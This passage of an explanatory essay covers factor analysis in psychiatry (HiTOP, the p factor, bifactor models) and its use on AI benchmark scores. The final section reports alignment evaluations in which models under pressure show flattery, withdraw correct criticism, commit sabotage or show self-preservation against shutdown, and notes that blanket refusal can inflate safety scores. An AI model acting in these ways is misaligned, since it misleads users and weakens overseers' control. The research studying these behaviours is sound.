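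But any continuous score has that advantage, including a plain count of DSM symptoms. The case for a hierarchy needs evidence that its levels add something, and Conway has an example. According to a theory called stress generation, people with major depression cause some of the stressful events in their own lives, such as losing a job after repeated absences. Conway and his colleagues interviewed about 800 young people at the ages of 15 and 20. Depression at 15 predicted more self-generated stress by 20, consistent with the theory.

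They then separated what all the emotional disorders had in common from what was unique to each. The common part, internalizing, had a moderate positive relationship with later stress, and the part unique to depression had only a small one. The part unique to panic disorder predicted less stress. A theory about depression had turned out to be mostly about internalizing, which a study comparing depressed people with healthy ones could not have shown. This is one study of one outcome, in a group with many children of depressed mothers, and Conway expects that ordinary diagnoses will sometimes turn out to be the best level of the hierarchy.

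Aftab accepts a commentator's point that systematic checks against outside evidence have concentrated on the spectra and have not yet covered the other levels. The middle of the hierarchy, where insomnia's placement changed, is therefore the least secure part on both counts.

### Whales and sharks

Haeffel and colleagues think HiTOP has a more fundamental problem. It groups symptoms that occur together, giving each equal importance, and has no theory of which ones matter more. If biologists had classified animals this way, they would have grouped whales with sharks, because both live in the sea, have fins and eat fish, and bats with birds. Biologists separate them because evolutionary theory implies that some features, such as warm blood and hair, are better evidence of ancestry than others.

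Like Ghaemi and Ruffalo with their example of chest pain, Haeffel and colleagues point to diseases that share symptoms but not causes or treatments, such as influenza, glandular fever and Lyme disease. Conversely, two people with the same disease, such as lupus, may have no symptoms in common.

DeYoung and other defenders of HiTOP replied in *Answering Questions About the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)* (2022) that the system is meant to describe disorders and does not claim to sort them by cause. They argued that it can be proved wrong, that researchers can revise it when new data arrive, and that evidence beyond the correlations already supports it. Haeffel's team answered in *The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) Is Not an Improvement* that simple structure still misrepresents how symptoms are related, and that putting people's symptom reports on a scale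 does not fix the faults of a folk classification.

The whale example is a weaker objection to factor analysis than it seems, because the method groups features rather than animals. A factor analysis of animals would probably produce one dimension for living in water, with high loadings for fins and swimming, and another for being a mammal, with high loadings for hair, milk and warm blood. A whale would score high on both and a shark only on the first. The analysis would fail to separate whales from sharks only if nobody had recorded any mammalian features. This is a real risk in psychiatry, where researchers mostly have questionnaires and don't know which features would distinguish conditions that look alike.

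The influenza example is stronger because two patients can have identical scores on every HiTOP dimension for different reasons, and no rotation or extra factor will separate them. Some of the outside evidence is also weaker than it sounds. HiTOP's supporters cite the heritability of its dimensions, but Haeffel and colleagues note that dog ownership is heritable too, and describe a study that found heritability even in a scale made of randomly chosen questions.

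### What correlations leave open

Researchers in the HiTOP consortium have since conceded part of this. The 2022 reply had called HiTOP atheoretical, but *Examining the foundational assumptions of the hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology* (Aftab, Wright and colleagues, 2026) sets out the system's theoretical assumptions. The 2026 paper's senior author is the same Colin DeYoung.

The most important assumption is that symptoms form a hierarchy. *The Philosophical Foundations of HiTOP* explains that many different models could fit the same correlations, so correlations alone cannot show that a hierarchy exists. Only other evidence could support it, such as finding that some biological markers are related to a whole spectrum and others to a single syndrome within it. The consortium drew the familiar HiTOP diagram to summarise many separate analyses, so the diagram is not itself a fitted model.

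A factor also does not have to be a cause. Worry can keep a person awake, lack of sleep causes fatigue, and a tired person has more to worry about. These three symptoms will correlate because they cause one another, and a factor analysis of them will produce a factor even though they have no common cause. Aftab and colleagues therefore treat a factor as a summary of what several measures share, and leave open what produces it. On this account, data showing that internalizing predicts later stress do not justify the natural inference that something inside people produces the stress.

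### Testing the dimensions of agenticness

The main lesson for AI is that factor analysis can only find patterns in the measures researchers supply. It cannot reveal a trait that nobody measured, and it will readily produce a factor from twenty versions of one test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel started with definitions of an agent, much as Allport and Odbert started with a dictionary. The four dimensions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose remain hypotheses until someone tests them on data from many systems.

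The published profiles are too few for that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suspect that autonomy and goal complexity are linked, and the two correlate at 0.43 across the four systems they scored. But with only four cases, a conventional 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.91 to 0.98, so the correlation provides almost no evidence either way.

Each dimension would also need at least three separate measures, even if a thousand systems were scored. In the worked example, recovering one loading took three measures of the same factor, but these profiles have only one score for each dimension. A researcher could test whether a single factor explained all four scores, but not whether each dimension reflects a single factor. The measures for autonomy might be how long a system works without human input, how often it asks for approval, and what share of its tasks it finishes without help.

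Twelve measures would give 66 correlations. A model with four related factors has to estimate 12 loadings and six correlations between factors, which leaves 48 degrees of freedom for testing whether the model fits. A failure could show that autonomy and goal complexity correlate at 0.95 and amount to one dimension, or that efficacy, which already combines the size of an impact with where it happens, splits into a digital factor and a physical one.

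The results depend on which systems are studied as well as which measures are used. If every system in the study could act only through a computer, physical impact would not vary, so it would correlate with nothing and drop out of the results. A researcher might then report that physical impact is not a dimension of agenticness, even though the sample included no cars or robots.

Personality psychologists could draw their measures from a vocabulary that millions of speakers had built up for their own purposes. Haeffel and colleagues point out that psychiatry has no equally complete list of symptoms. AI researchers mostly have benchmarks, which developers wrote to track whatever they were trying to improve at the time. There are many coding tests because customers pay for coding, but far fewer tests of how a system behaves without supervision. A factor analysis of the existing tests would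 probably find a strong coding factor and could easily miss autonomy.

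## What a general factor is and what it can be taken to mean

Factor analysis often produces a general factor, one on which nearly all the measures in a set load. The best-known example comes from intelligence research. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as defining words and copying patterns with blocks. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, g, accounts for this.

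Symptoms of different mental disorders also correlate positively. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2023) analysed twelve symptom scales from about 2,000 British twins aged 18, covering problems as different as eating disorders, tobacco dependence and hearing voices. All 66 correlations between the scales were positive, though some were weak. They ranged from 0.04 to 0.50, with an average of 0.23. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold.

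An earlier paper by much the same team, *The p Factor* (2014), named the general factor of psychopathology p. The data came from the Dunedin study, which has followed about 1,000 people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973. The researchers combined interviews from ages 18 to 38, so someone who was depressed at 21 and dependent on alcohol at 32 counted as having had both problems. They first found three factors: internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder. These correlated strongly with one another, which suggested a broader factor.

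Caspi and colleagues chose their model partly by accident. They recall that they had tested and rejected a single factor in the 1990s, when the same people were about 20. When they returned to the idea with more data, the software could not estimate their first model. Then another group published a different kind of model that worked, and Caspi and colleagues adopted it.

### Higher-order and bifactor models

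In the higher-order model, which failed, the general factor acts through narrower ones. For example, p influences internalizing, and internalizing influences insomnia. In the bifactor model that replaced it, p influences insomnia directly, alongside a separate internalizing factor that is unrelated to p.

In the higher-order model, "internalizing" therefore means everything that depression, anxiety and similar problems share, whereas in the bifactor model it means only what they still share after the analyst has removed p. In the British twins that was almost nothing, since loadings on the bifactor model's internalizing factor averaged 0.23 and none was statistically significant.

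A higher-order model with only three narrower factors is hard to prove wrong. In the British data, externalizing, internalizing and thought disorder had loadings of 0.61, 0.88 and 0.79 on p. Multiplying 0.61 by 0.79 gives 0.48, which is exactly the correlation between externalizing and thought disorder. But this match doesn't test the model, because the model has three loadings to fit only three correlations.

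The bifactor model can be tested against the higher-order model, but the comparison is biased towards the bifactor model. Suppose that, in a higher-order model, internalizing has a loading of 0.8 on p, and low mood and insomnia have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on internalizing. Low mood then has a loading of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on p, and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 on the part of internalizing that is unrelated to p (0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). For insomnia, the loadings are 0.40 and 0.30. The ratio is 4 to 3 for both symptoms, and in the higher-order model it must be the same for every internalizing symptom, whereas in the bifactor model it can vary.

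The bifactor model drops that requirement, so it can reproduce any pattern the higher-order model can, and many others. Real data always contain small irregularities, such as those caused by two scales with similar wording, and the extra freedom lets the bifactor model fit them. *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?* (van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues, 2017) cites simulations in which the data came from a higher-order model but the usual fit indices still tended to be better for the bifactor model. In the British data the comparative fit index was 0.94 for the bifactor model and 0.92 for the higher-order one, a difference too small to choose between them given that bias. A single-factor model fitted badly, at 0.75.

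van Bork and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that neither model tests whether a general cause exists. When every measure correlates positively with every other, the factors will too, and an analyst who keeps factoring them must end up with one factor at the top. A general factor that fits well is therefore hardly more informative than the positive correlations themselves.

The choice of model matters less for people's scores, so researchers can largely agree on who has a high p even if they disagree about what p is. Caspi and colleagues calculated each twin's p in seven ways. Scores from the one-factor, higher-order and standard bifactor models correlated at 0.98 or more, although two less common versions of the bifactor model correlated at only 0.69. All seven scores were similarly related to childhood maltreatment, family history of mental illness and other risk factors.

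### Omega hierarchical

Clinicians are more likely to add up a patient's symptoms than to fit a bifactor model, so it helps to know how far the total reflects the general factor. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variation in total scores that is due to the general factor:

ω<sub>H</sub> = (sum of the loadings on the general factor)² / (variance of the total score)

Suppose twelve symptom scales fall into three groups of four, and each scale loads 0.5 on the general factor and 0.5 on its own group's factor. The general factor contributes (12 × 0.5)² = 36 to the variance of the total score. Each group factor contributes (4 × 0.5)² = 4, which makes 12 for all three. The half of each scale's variance that no factor explains adds 12 × 0.5 = 6. Omega hierarchical is therefore 36 / 54, or 0.67.

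Yet the general factor explains only 25% of the variation in any one scale. It accounts for most of the variation in the total score because it affects all twelve scales in the same direction, while the other influences partly cancel out. With 24 scales in six groups of four, instead of twelve in three groups, and the same loadings, omega hierarchical would be 0.80, although the general factor would be no stronger. Omega hierarchical can therefore be high because the questionnaire is long.

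Explained common variance avoids this problem. It is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors together explain, which is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50 in both versions of the example.

For the British twins, omega hierarchical ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, depending on the version of the bifactor model, and explained common variance ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. So a total symptom score mostly reflects p, but Caspi and colleagues would want an explained common variance of at least 0.85 before treating the symptoms as a single dimension.

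### Ten diagnoses in Sweden

A much larger study gave similar results. *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor* (Liu, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2024) used ten psychiatric diagnoses from Swedish health registers for 580,891 pairs of siblings, who were 24 years old on average. The first eigenvalue was 4.82 and the second was 1.39. Since there were ten diagnoses, the first factor could account for about 48% of the variation before rotation.

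The researchers then rotated the solution into a general factor and three narrower ones. Every diagnosis loaded positively on p, from 0.35 for eating disorders to 0.68 for depression and drug misuse. If each diagnosis is treated as a continuous tendency, the published loadings imply an omega hierarchical of about 0.66 and an explained common variance of about 0.53. Both figures are close to the British ones, even though the British team interviewed people about symptoms and the Swedish team used records of psychiatric care.

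Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether very high scores on p have different genetic origins from moderate ones. Severe intellectual disability does differ from mild disability in this way. It seldom runs in families, probably because rare mutations and injuries cause most of it. They found no such difference for p. The more diagnoses an older sibling had, the more the younger one had on average, and the relationship looked linear even at very high counts. In 17,170 pairs of twins, genetic differences accounted for an estimated 41% of the variation overall, and the estimates for people with extreme scores were 42% to 45%.

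This suggests that p is continuous up to its extreme end, but it does not show that p is a single thing. Van Bork and colleagues point out that if whatever makes disorders correlate is partly heritable, the general factor will look heritable.

### Can researchers measure p well?

Erik Pettersson, who also worked on the Swedish study, defends p against its critics in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* (2025). He first addresses the complaint that p is only a complicated way of counting diagnoses. Fried, Greene and Eaton (2021), in *The p factor is the sum of its parts, for now*, had compared p with a plain count of diagnoses, using a US survey of 43,093 people with a follow-up of 34,653. The two correlated at between 0.87 and 1.00.

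Pettersson replies that a high correlation between a total and its factor is normally welcome, because it means the total is reliable. He also thinks the correlation was inflated, because the analysis did not allow the count to correlate with the narrower factors. When he allowed this in Swedish data, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.57.

The second reply weakens the first. If 0.57 is typical, p accounts for only about a third of the variation in the count (0.57² = 0.32), which makes the count a poor substitute for p. Liu and colleagues used such a count and found it reliable among people well above average on p, but it can't distinguish well among the many people who have no diagnosis.

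Critics also doubt that p is the same from one study to the next. Watts, Greene and colleagues found in *A critical evaluation of the p-factor literature* (2023) that three scales thought to be central to p had loadings from 0.17 to 0.87 in studies using the same family of questionnaires. Pettersson traced the eight lowest loadings to a single Dutch project, and six of those to teachers' ratings of six-year-olds.

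Pettersson also removed one measure at a time from ten datasets to see whether p changed. The new loadings scored 0.97 or higher against the old on the usual measure of similarity, where 1 means identical. He acknowledges that this measure tends to be high when all the loadings are positive. Ordinary correlations between the old and new loadings fell as low as 0.31 in one clinical sample, where 72% of the patients had major depression and the diagnoses correlated only weakly.

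In his most striking test, he reversed the order of the loadings. In one dataset, for example, depression had the highest loading of 14 diagnoses and eating disorders the lowest, so he gave each the other's loading and reversed the rest in the same way. Across eight samples and two kinds of model, people's new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.87 on average. This shows that p scores are robust, but it is also what one would expect if p were little more than a count of problems, because a count ignores the loadings.

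Another worry is that p comes from the raters, such as a parent who takes a dim view of everything a child does. Pettersson reports that total problem scores from children, parents and teachers correlate at 0.54 on average, so rater bias can't be the whole explanation. General factor scores also predict later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses, even when information about those outcomes comes from a different source.

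Pettersson makes a good case that p can be measured reasonably well and that it predicts things that matter. But he concedes that a process with no general cause can still produce data with a general factor.

### Four readings of the same correlations

There are at least four ways to read p:

- **A common cause.** Something in people raises their risk of every disorder. In *All for One and One for All* (2018), Caspi and Moffitt describe p as influencing hundreds of symptoms.
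- **A summary index.** p describes how many problems a person has and how bad they are. Fried and colleagues compare it with a count of flu symptoms, which is a rough guide to how ill someone is but doesn't make anyone ill.
- **A network.** Symptoms cause one another, as in the earlier example of worry, lack of sleep and fatigue.
- **Many small shared causes.** Each disorder has many causes, and any two disorders happen to share some of them. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a sampling model of this kind for intelligence in 1916, as an alternative to Spearman's g.

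Three of the four readings are claims about why the problems occur together. The index reading leaves that open, so it doesn't compete with them in quite the way they compete with each other.

Thomson's idea is the least intuitive, so an invented example may help. In this example, six influences, equally strong and unrelated to one another, determine people's levels of four disorders. Each influence affects exactly two of the disorders.

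| Influence | Depression | Alcohol dependence | ADHD | Psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | yes | yes | | |
| Poor sleep | yes | | yes | |
| Bullying in childhood | yes | | | yes |
| Impulsivity | | yes | yes | |
| Friends who use drugs | | yes | | yes |
| Complications at birth | | | yes | yes |

Each disorder depends on three influences and shares one of them with each of the other disorders, so every pair correlates at 1/3. A single factor reproduces these correlations perfectly if every disorder has a loading of 0.58 on it, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.33. That loading is close to the Swedish study's average of 0.55. Omega hierarchical is 0.67, about the same as in the British and Swedish data. Yet no influence in the table affects more than two of the four disorders.

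### Evidence that could separate them

In the British twins, maltreatment, poverty, low childhood IQ and a family history of mental illness were each about equally related to internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder. That is hard to reconcile with each kind of disorder having separate causes, but it doesn't show whether these risks work through one common pathway or many.

Experiments could be more informative. Suppose researchers gave a sleep treatment to randomly chosen patients and it cured their insomnia. If a common cause produces all the symptoms, curing one should leave the others unchanged. But if symptoms cause one another, fatigue should improve next, and perhaps worry after that. In the invented table, where poor sleep is one of the shared causes, depression and ADHD should improve but alcohol dependence and psychosis should not.

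Genetic variants allow a similar test without an experiment. If a variant affects disorders only through p, its association with each disorder should be proportional to that disorder's loading on p. Pettersson describes a 2022 study in which Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues examined eleven disorders and found 66 variants linked to p in a bifactor model but only two in a higher-order model. They concluded that a single dimension of genetic risk was of little use.

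Pettersson simulated the test and found that it rejected the role of p about 98% of the time when a variant affected both p and at least one narrower factor. The genetic results are therefore evidence against variants that act only through p, but many variants could still affect p along with something else.

How the general factor changes with age is relevant to the network reading. Pettersson argues that if internalizing and externalizing problems caused each other, they would become harder to tell apart as people grew up, and the general factor would get stronger. A meta-analysis of 65 longitudinal studies found that the factor's strength stayed constant from childhood to adolescence. This is evidence against broad kinds of problem causing each other over years. It is weaker evidence against symptoms reinforcing one another within days and then settling down before anyone measures them,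 and Pettersson himself advises caution.

Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025), in *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, tested for such influences over longer periods by surveying Norwegian twins three times between the ages of 12 and 22. Changes in either the general factor of psychopathology or a general factor of personality had almost no effect on the other. A similar study of individual symptoms, with surveys days apart instead of years, would test the network reading more directly.

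People who favour a common cause also have to say what it is. *Defining the p-factor* (Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro, 2023) lists five proposals: neuroticism, impulsive reactions to emotion, disordered thinking, low cognitive ability and impairment. *The general factor of psychopathology* (2020) describes an index of impairment as the most plausible, but impairment is at least partly a result of having symptoms. Pettersson tentatively suggests difficulty adjusting self-control to the situation. None of these proposals is generally accepted, so the common-cause reading remains a hypothesis. The index reading does not require a common cause, but it explains little.

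### The dispute over personality functioning

A similar argument arose in 2025 over a narrower score, personality functioning, which is how well people maintain an identity, direct their lives, understand others and form close relationships. The Alternative Model for Personality Disorders (AMPD), in Section III of DSM-5, uses it to rate severity. Ludwig Ohse and colleagues had analysed it with a bifactor model, which treats it largely as a general factor.

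Zavlis (2025), in *Personality Functioning Is Not a Unitary Entity*, reanalysed their data on 277 people and argued for two factors, one for problems with the self and one for problems with other people. Two factors fitted the twelve subscales much better than one, with a comparative fit index of 0.98 against 0.88. Problems with the self were mainly related to unstable emotions and depression, whereas problems with others were mainly related to suspicion and withdrawal.

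Ohse's team replied in *The Total Score of the Level of Personality Functioning Scale* (Zimmermann, Kerber and colleagues, 2025) that nobody had claimed a single factor explains everything, so rejecting that model proves little. They also found that Zavlis had improved the two-factor model's fit with six extra adjustments. Without these, the fit fell to 0.93, and the two factors correlated at 0.84. Their own bifactor model had an explained common variance of 0.84 and an omega hierarchical of 0.92, which they consider "unidimensional enough" to justify a total score.

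The two sides disagree less about the data than it seems, because a strong general factor and two closely related factors are nearly the same description. If two factors correlate at 0.84 and all the loadings are equal, rewriting them as a general factor and two leftover factors gives an explained common variance of exactly 0.84. The real loadings were not equal, so the exact match between the correlation and the explained common variance is partly luck.

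They disagree about theory. Zimmermann and colleagues see a continuum of severity, perhaps reflecting how mature a personality is. Zavlis sees two capacities, autonomy and relatedness, and regards general factors as abstractions without much meaning. *Personality Functioning Cannot Only Be One Thing*, a later paper, goes further and describes a changing balance between the two capacities. An omega hierarchical of 0.92 isn't evidence for one of these theories over another, because it shows only that the total precisely measures whatever the subscales share.

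Clinicians need to know how often a total score hides useful information. If the two factors correlate at 0.84 and scores are normally distributed, about 8% of people would have scores on the two factors that differ by more than one standard deviation. A total score would describe most patients well, but it could be the same for someone who has no settled sense of identity and someone who has one but cannot get along with anybody. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that looking at the two domains separately can be valuable and that both models can be justified.

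## Shared factors found in measurements of AI systems

AI models show a positive manifold too. A model that does well on one benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually does well on others, even if one contains mathematics problems and another contains coding tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. By comparison, the correlations between symptom scales in the British twins averaged 0.23.

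### Counting the factors in capability

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding, long documents, following instructions and using tools. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every loading was high, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many disciplines, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

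Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings, such as everyday language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

Earlier studies had disagreed in the same way. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) summarises two of them. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 cognitive tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and found one dominant factor, which explained 66% of the variation.

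Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Maimon and colleagues used a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated. If all 44 tasks share a general factor, this rotation divides it among the eight factors, so even a strong general factor can't appear separately. Their criteria for how many factors to keep were also lenient, since they looked for eigenvalues above 1 and enough factors to explain 85% of the variation. By the 85% standard, even the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed would need more than one factor. With 44 unrelated measures and 60 models, chance alone would produce more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1.

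Some of the eight factors look weak. For example, the highest positive loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38. But when Maimon and colleagues dropped 30% of the models at random and repeated the analysis, they found all eight again. The factors are therefore probably not just noise, though a stable factor can still be minor compared with what all the tasks share.

The tasks also differed. Maimon and colleagues included sorting film reviews into positive and negative, summarising news and spotting offensive comments, while most of the ten benchmarks in the one-factor study test difficult reasoning or coding. The range of AI models tested probably matters at least as much. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the earlier factor models ignored model size, the number of adjustable values in the network. Large models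 beat small ones at nearly everything, so in a sample with both, the dominant factor may mostly measure size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this model removed the dominant factor and did better on measures of fit that favour simpler models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a slope *a* that determines how quickly scores rise with capability:

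expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Software estimates all three from whatever scores exist. A model needs results on only four benchmarks, and the index can compare two models with no benchmarks in common if results from other models link those benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be expected to get 27% and GPT-5 73%.

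The formula treats capability as a single dimension. Epoch AI finds that its predictions match real scores very well, which is evidence that one dimension is a good summary. Looking for other dimensions requires a different analysis or separate indices. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model with an overall index of 155 could score 160 in mathematics.

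### Release date, size and ancestry

A strong general factor is not enough to show that AI systems have a general ability. Newer models are better at almost everything, and this alone can make unrelated abilities correlate.

Suppose that developers improve two abilities, say proofreading and map reading, by 2 points a month each. Models' scores on each ability vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 8 points, and a model that is unusually good at one for its release date is no more likely to be unusually good at the other. If release dates are spread evenly over 24 months, they add 2² × 24² / 12 = 192 to the variance of each score, and everything else adds 8² = 64. Across these models, the two abilities therefore correlate at 192 / (192 + 64) = 0.75.

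| Span of release dates | Variance due to date | Correlation between the unrelated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 12 | 0.16 |
| 12 months | 48 | 0.43 |
| 24 months | 192 | 0.75 |
| 36 months | 432 | 0.87 |

Ten such abilities, over 24 months, would give a single factor that explains 75% of the variation, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The numbers in this example were chosen to match theirs, so it shows that release dates could produce a figure that high, not that they did. The ten scores would have a common source, but that source would be release date.

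Epoch AI warns about this in its data. Its results for one measure, the length of task a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. In a core set of five benchmarks and 19 models, one component accounted for 90% of the variation. The correlations stayed positive after the removal of a straight-line time trend, so steady improvement over time doesn't explain all of them. Model size could explain some of the remaining correlation, because companies often release a large and a small model together, and the large one usually scores higher on every test. A straight line also leaves some of the time trend in the data if progress speeds up or slows down.

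Some models are also built from others. A company may train several products from the same base model, and other developers may adapt it further, so these models share strengths and weaknesses that the base model happened to have. Biologists face the same problem when they compare related species. The 60 models in the eight-factor study came from 24 families, an average of 2.5 per family. If scores within a family correlated at 0.8 on each task, then for two unrelated tasks the 60 models would count as only about 60 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 31 independent ones. Chance could then plausibly produce a correlation of 0.35 between the tasks, compared with 0.25 for 60 independent models.

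Whether to treat size and date as nuisance variables depends on the question. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so correlations alone can't establish the deep one, just as they can't establish the common-cause reading of p. The two could be distinguished if a developer stopped paying to improve one ability, because in the contingent world that ability would fall behind while the rest improved.

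Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training, though outsiders rarely know what the training included. Haznitrama and colleagues did roughly this when they gave ten models picture puzzles from a human reasoning test. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

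### Is there a separate agentic factor?

Two of the ten benchmarks in the one-factor study are agentic, meaning that a model must take many steps and use tools. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and in τ-Bench the model serves a simulated customer. The two benchmarks loaded 0.83 and 0.82 on the same factor as the science questions, so their scores would have a correlation of 0.68 if they shared only that factor. A higher actual correlation would mean that they share something beyond general capability, but two measures are too few to establish a separate factor.

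Epoch AI's component analysis had more agentic benchmarks. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation and had positive weights throughout. The second was only borderline significant when compared with random data. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
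| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

This looks like an agentic factor, but the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title. The component may reflect one company's priorities, passed down through a family of models, rather than a general difference among AI systems. Distinguishing between these explanations would require finding the same pattern among models from a single company, or in several companies'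 models.

The method also partly forces the contrast with vision and mathematics. Components must be uncorrelated, so if the first has only positive weights, the second must have some of each sign, and some tasks had to end up opposite the agentic ones. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which could exaggerate how alike related models are. The result is weak evidence for a separate agentic factor, and Epoch AI itself treats it as only slight evidence for the contingent world.

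*One Capability or Many?* (2026) provides better evidence. After adjustment for release date, it reports three factors: one for agentic and realistic work tasks, one for academic knowledge, and one for physics and hard reasoning. All four benchmarks of economically useful work loaded most strongly on the first. This is close to what a separate agentic factor should look like. But tests can form a factor just because they share a format, and the agentic benchmarks differ from the academic ones in format too. They score long tasks with tools or use human judges, while the academic ones score single answers.

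*PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect the factor to be only partly separate. Fixing faults in real software requires planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper non-agentic tests already measure all three. The paper therefore proposes predicting agentic scores from carefully selected non-agentic questions. If that works well for new models, agentic benchmarks would add little information to ordinary ones.

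Benchmarks mostly record whether a model completed the task, so even a clearly separate factor would reflect skill at agentic tasks, which is different from agenticness. A model might complete a ten-hour task whenever someone asks it to but do nothing in between, while another might act constantly without instructions and do it badly.

### Alignment and safety

Petrova and Burden applied the same methods to behaviour. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios that put the models under pressure. In one, a user claims impressive credentials to make the model withdraw a correct criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and the scores covered 37 behaviours, including flattery, protecting privacy and long-running sabotage. The first principal component, which Petrova and Burden describe as a general alignment factor, explained 60.2% of the variation, and the second explained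 7.8%.

The study has more behaviours than models. Scores from 24 models can contain at most 23 independent components, however many behaviours the researchers measure, so the finer structure is unreliable. This limit does not undermine the large first component, whose eigenvalue was 22.28, while random data of the same shape would rarely exceed 5.34. The second eigenvalue, about 2.9, was below that threshold, but the first component had already accounted for most of the variation, so a smaller real factor could easily have fallen below the threshold too.

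The general factor is partly capability. It correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index among the 19 models that had both scores. The behaviours correlated with one another at 0.54 on average. If they all had equal loadings on the general factor and depended on capability only through it, holding capability constant would reduce that average to roughly 0.36. The remaining correlation may arise because developers train for many kinds of good behaviour at the same time, as Petrova and Burden suggest.

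Another possible explanation is that one model judged everything. If its scores partly reflect the overall polish of an answer, that would inflate all 666 correlations. Human raters' scores correlated strongly with the judge's, at 0.84 over 50 scenarios, but the raters and the judge agreed poorly on which specific faults a conversation contained, with a score of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One would expect this pattern if both were partly scoring a general impression.

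Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. A loading that small accounts for about 1% of the variation in self-preservation scores and, with 24 models, is indistinguishable from zero. The safest reading is that a model's general alignment score does not predict how it reacts to being shut down. Petrova and Burden take the loading to mean that models with stronger self-preserving tendencies are less aligned in other ways, but their scale seems to imply the opposite. A 5 stands for exemplary behaviour and a 1 for the problem being tested, so a high score should mean little self-preservation, and the negative loading would mean that the generally better models showed slightly more of it.

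Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found less unity. They collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks containing more than 5,000 questions. Item response theory uses the same curve as the Epoch index but applies it to single questions, so each question has its own difficulty and slope. This gave each model an ability score on each benchmark, and the researchers factor-analysed the scores of the 134 models with complete data.

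| Factors | Variation explained | Comparative fit index (standard 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | not given; other fit measures poor |
| 2 | 69% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.97 |

They chose three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests at one end and a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful at the other. The correlations between two of the refusal benchmarks and this one ranged from −0.77 to −0.67. Refusing more of everything can therefore raise a model's average safety score. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

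The third factor is less convincing. It rests mainly on two benchmarks that correlate at 0.58, the only two of the eight in which answers are judged safe or unsafe by searching them for set phrases. The factor could reflect this scoring method as easily as a kind of harm. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between them.

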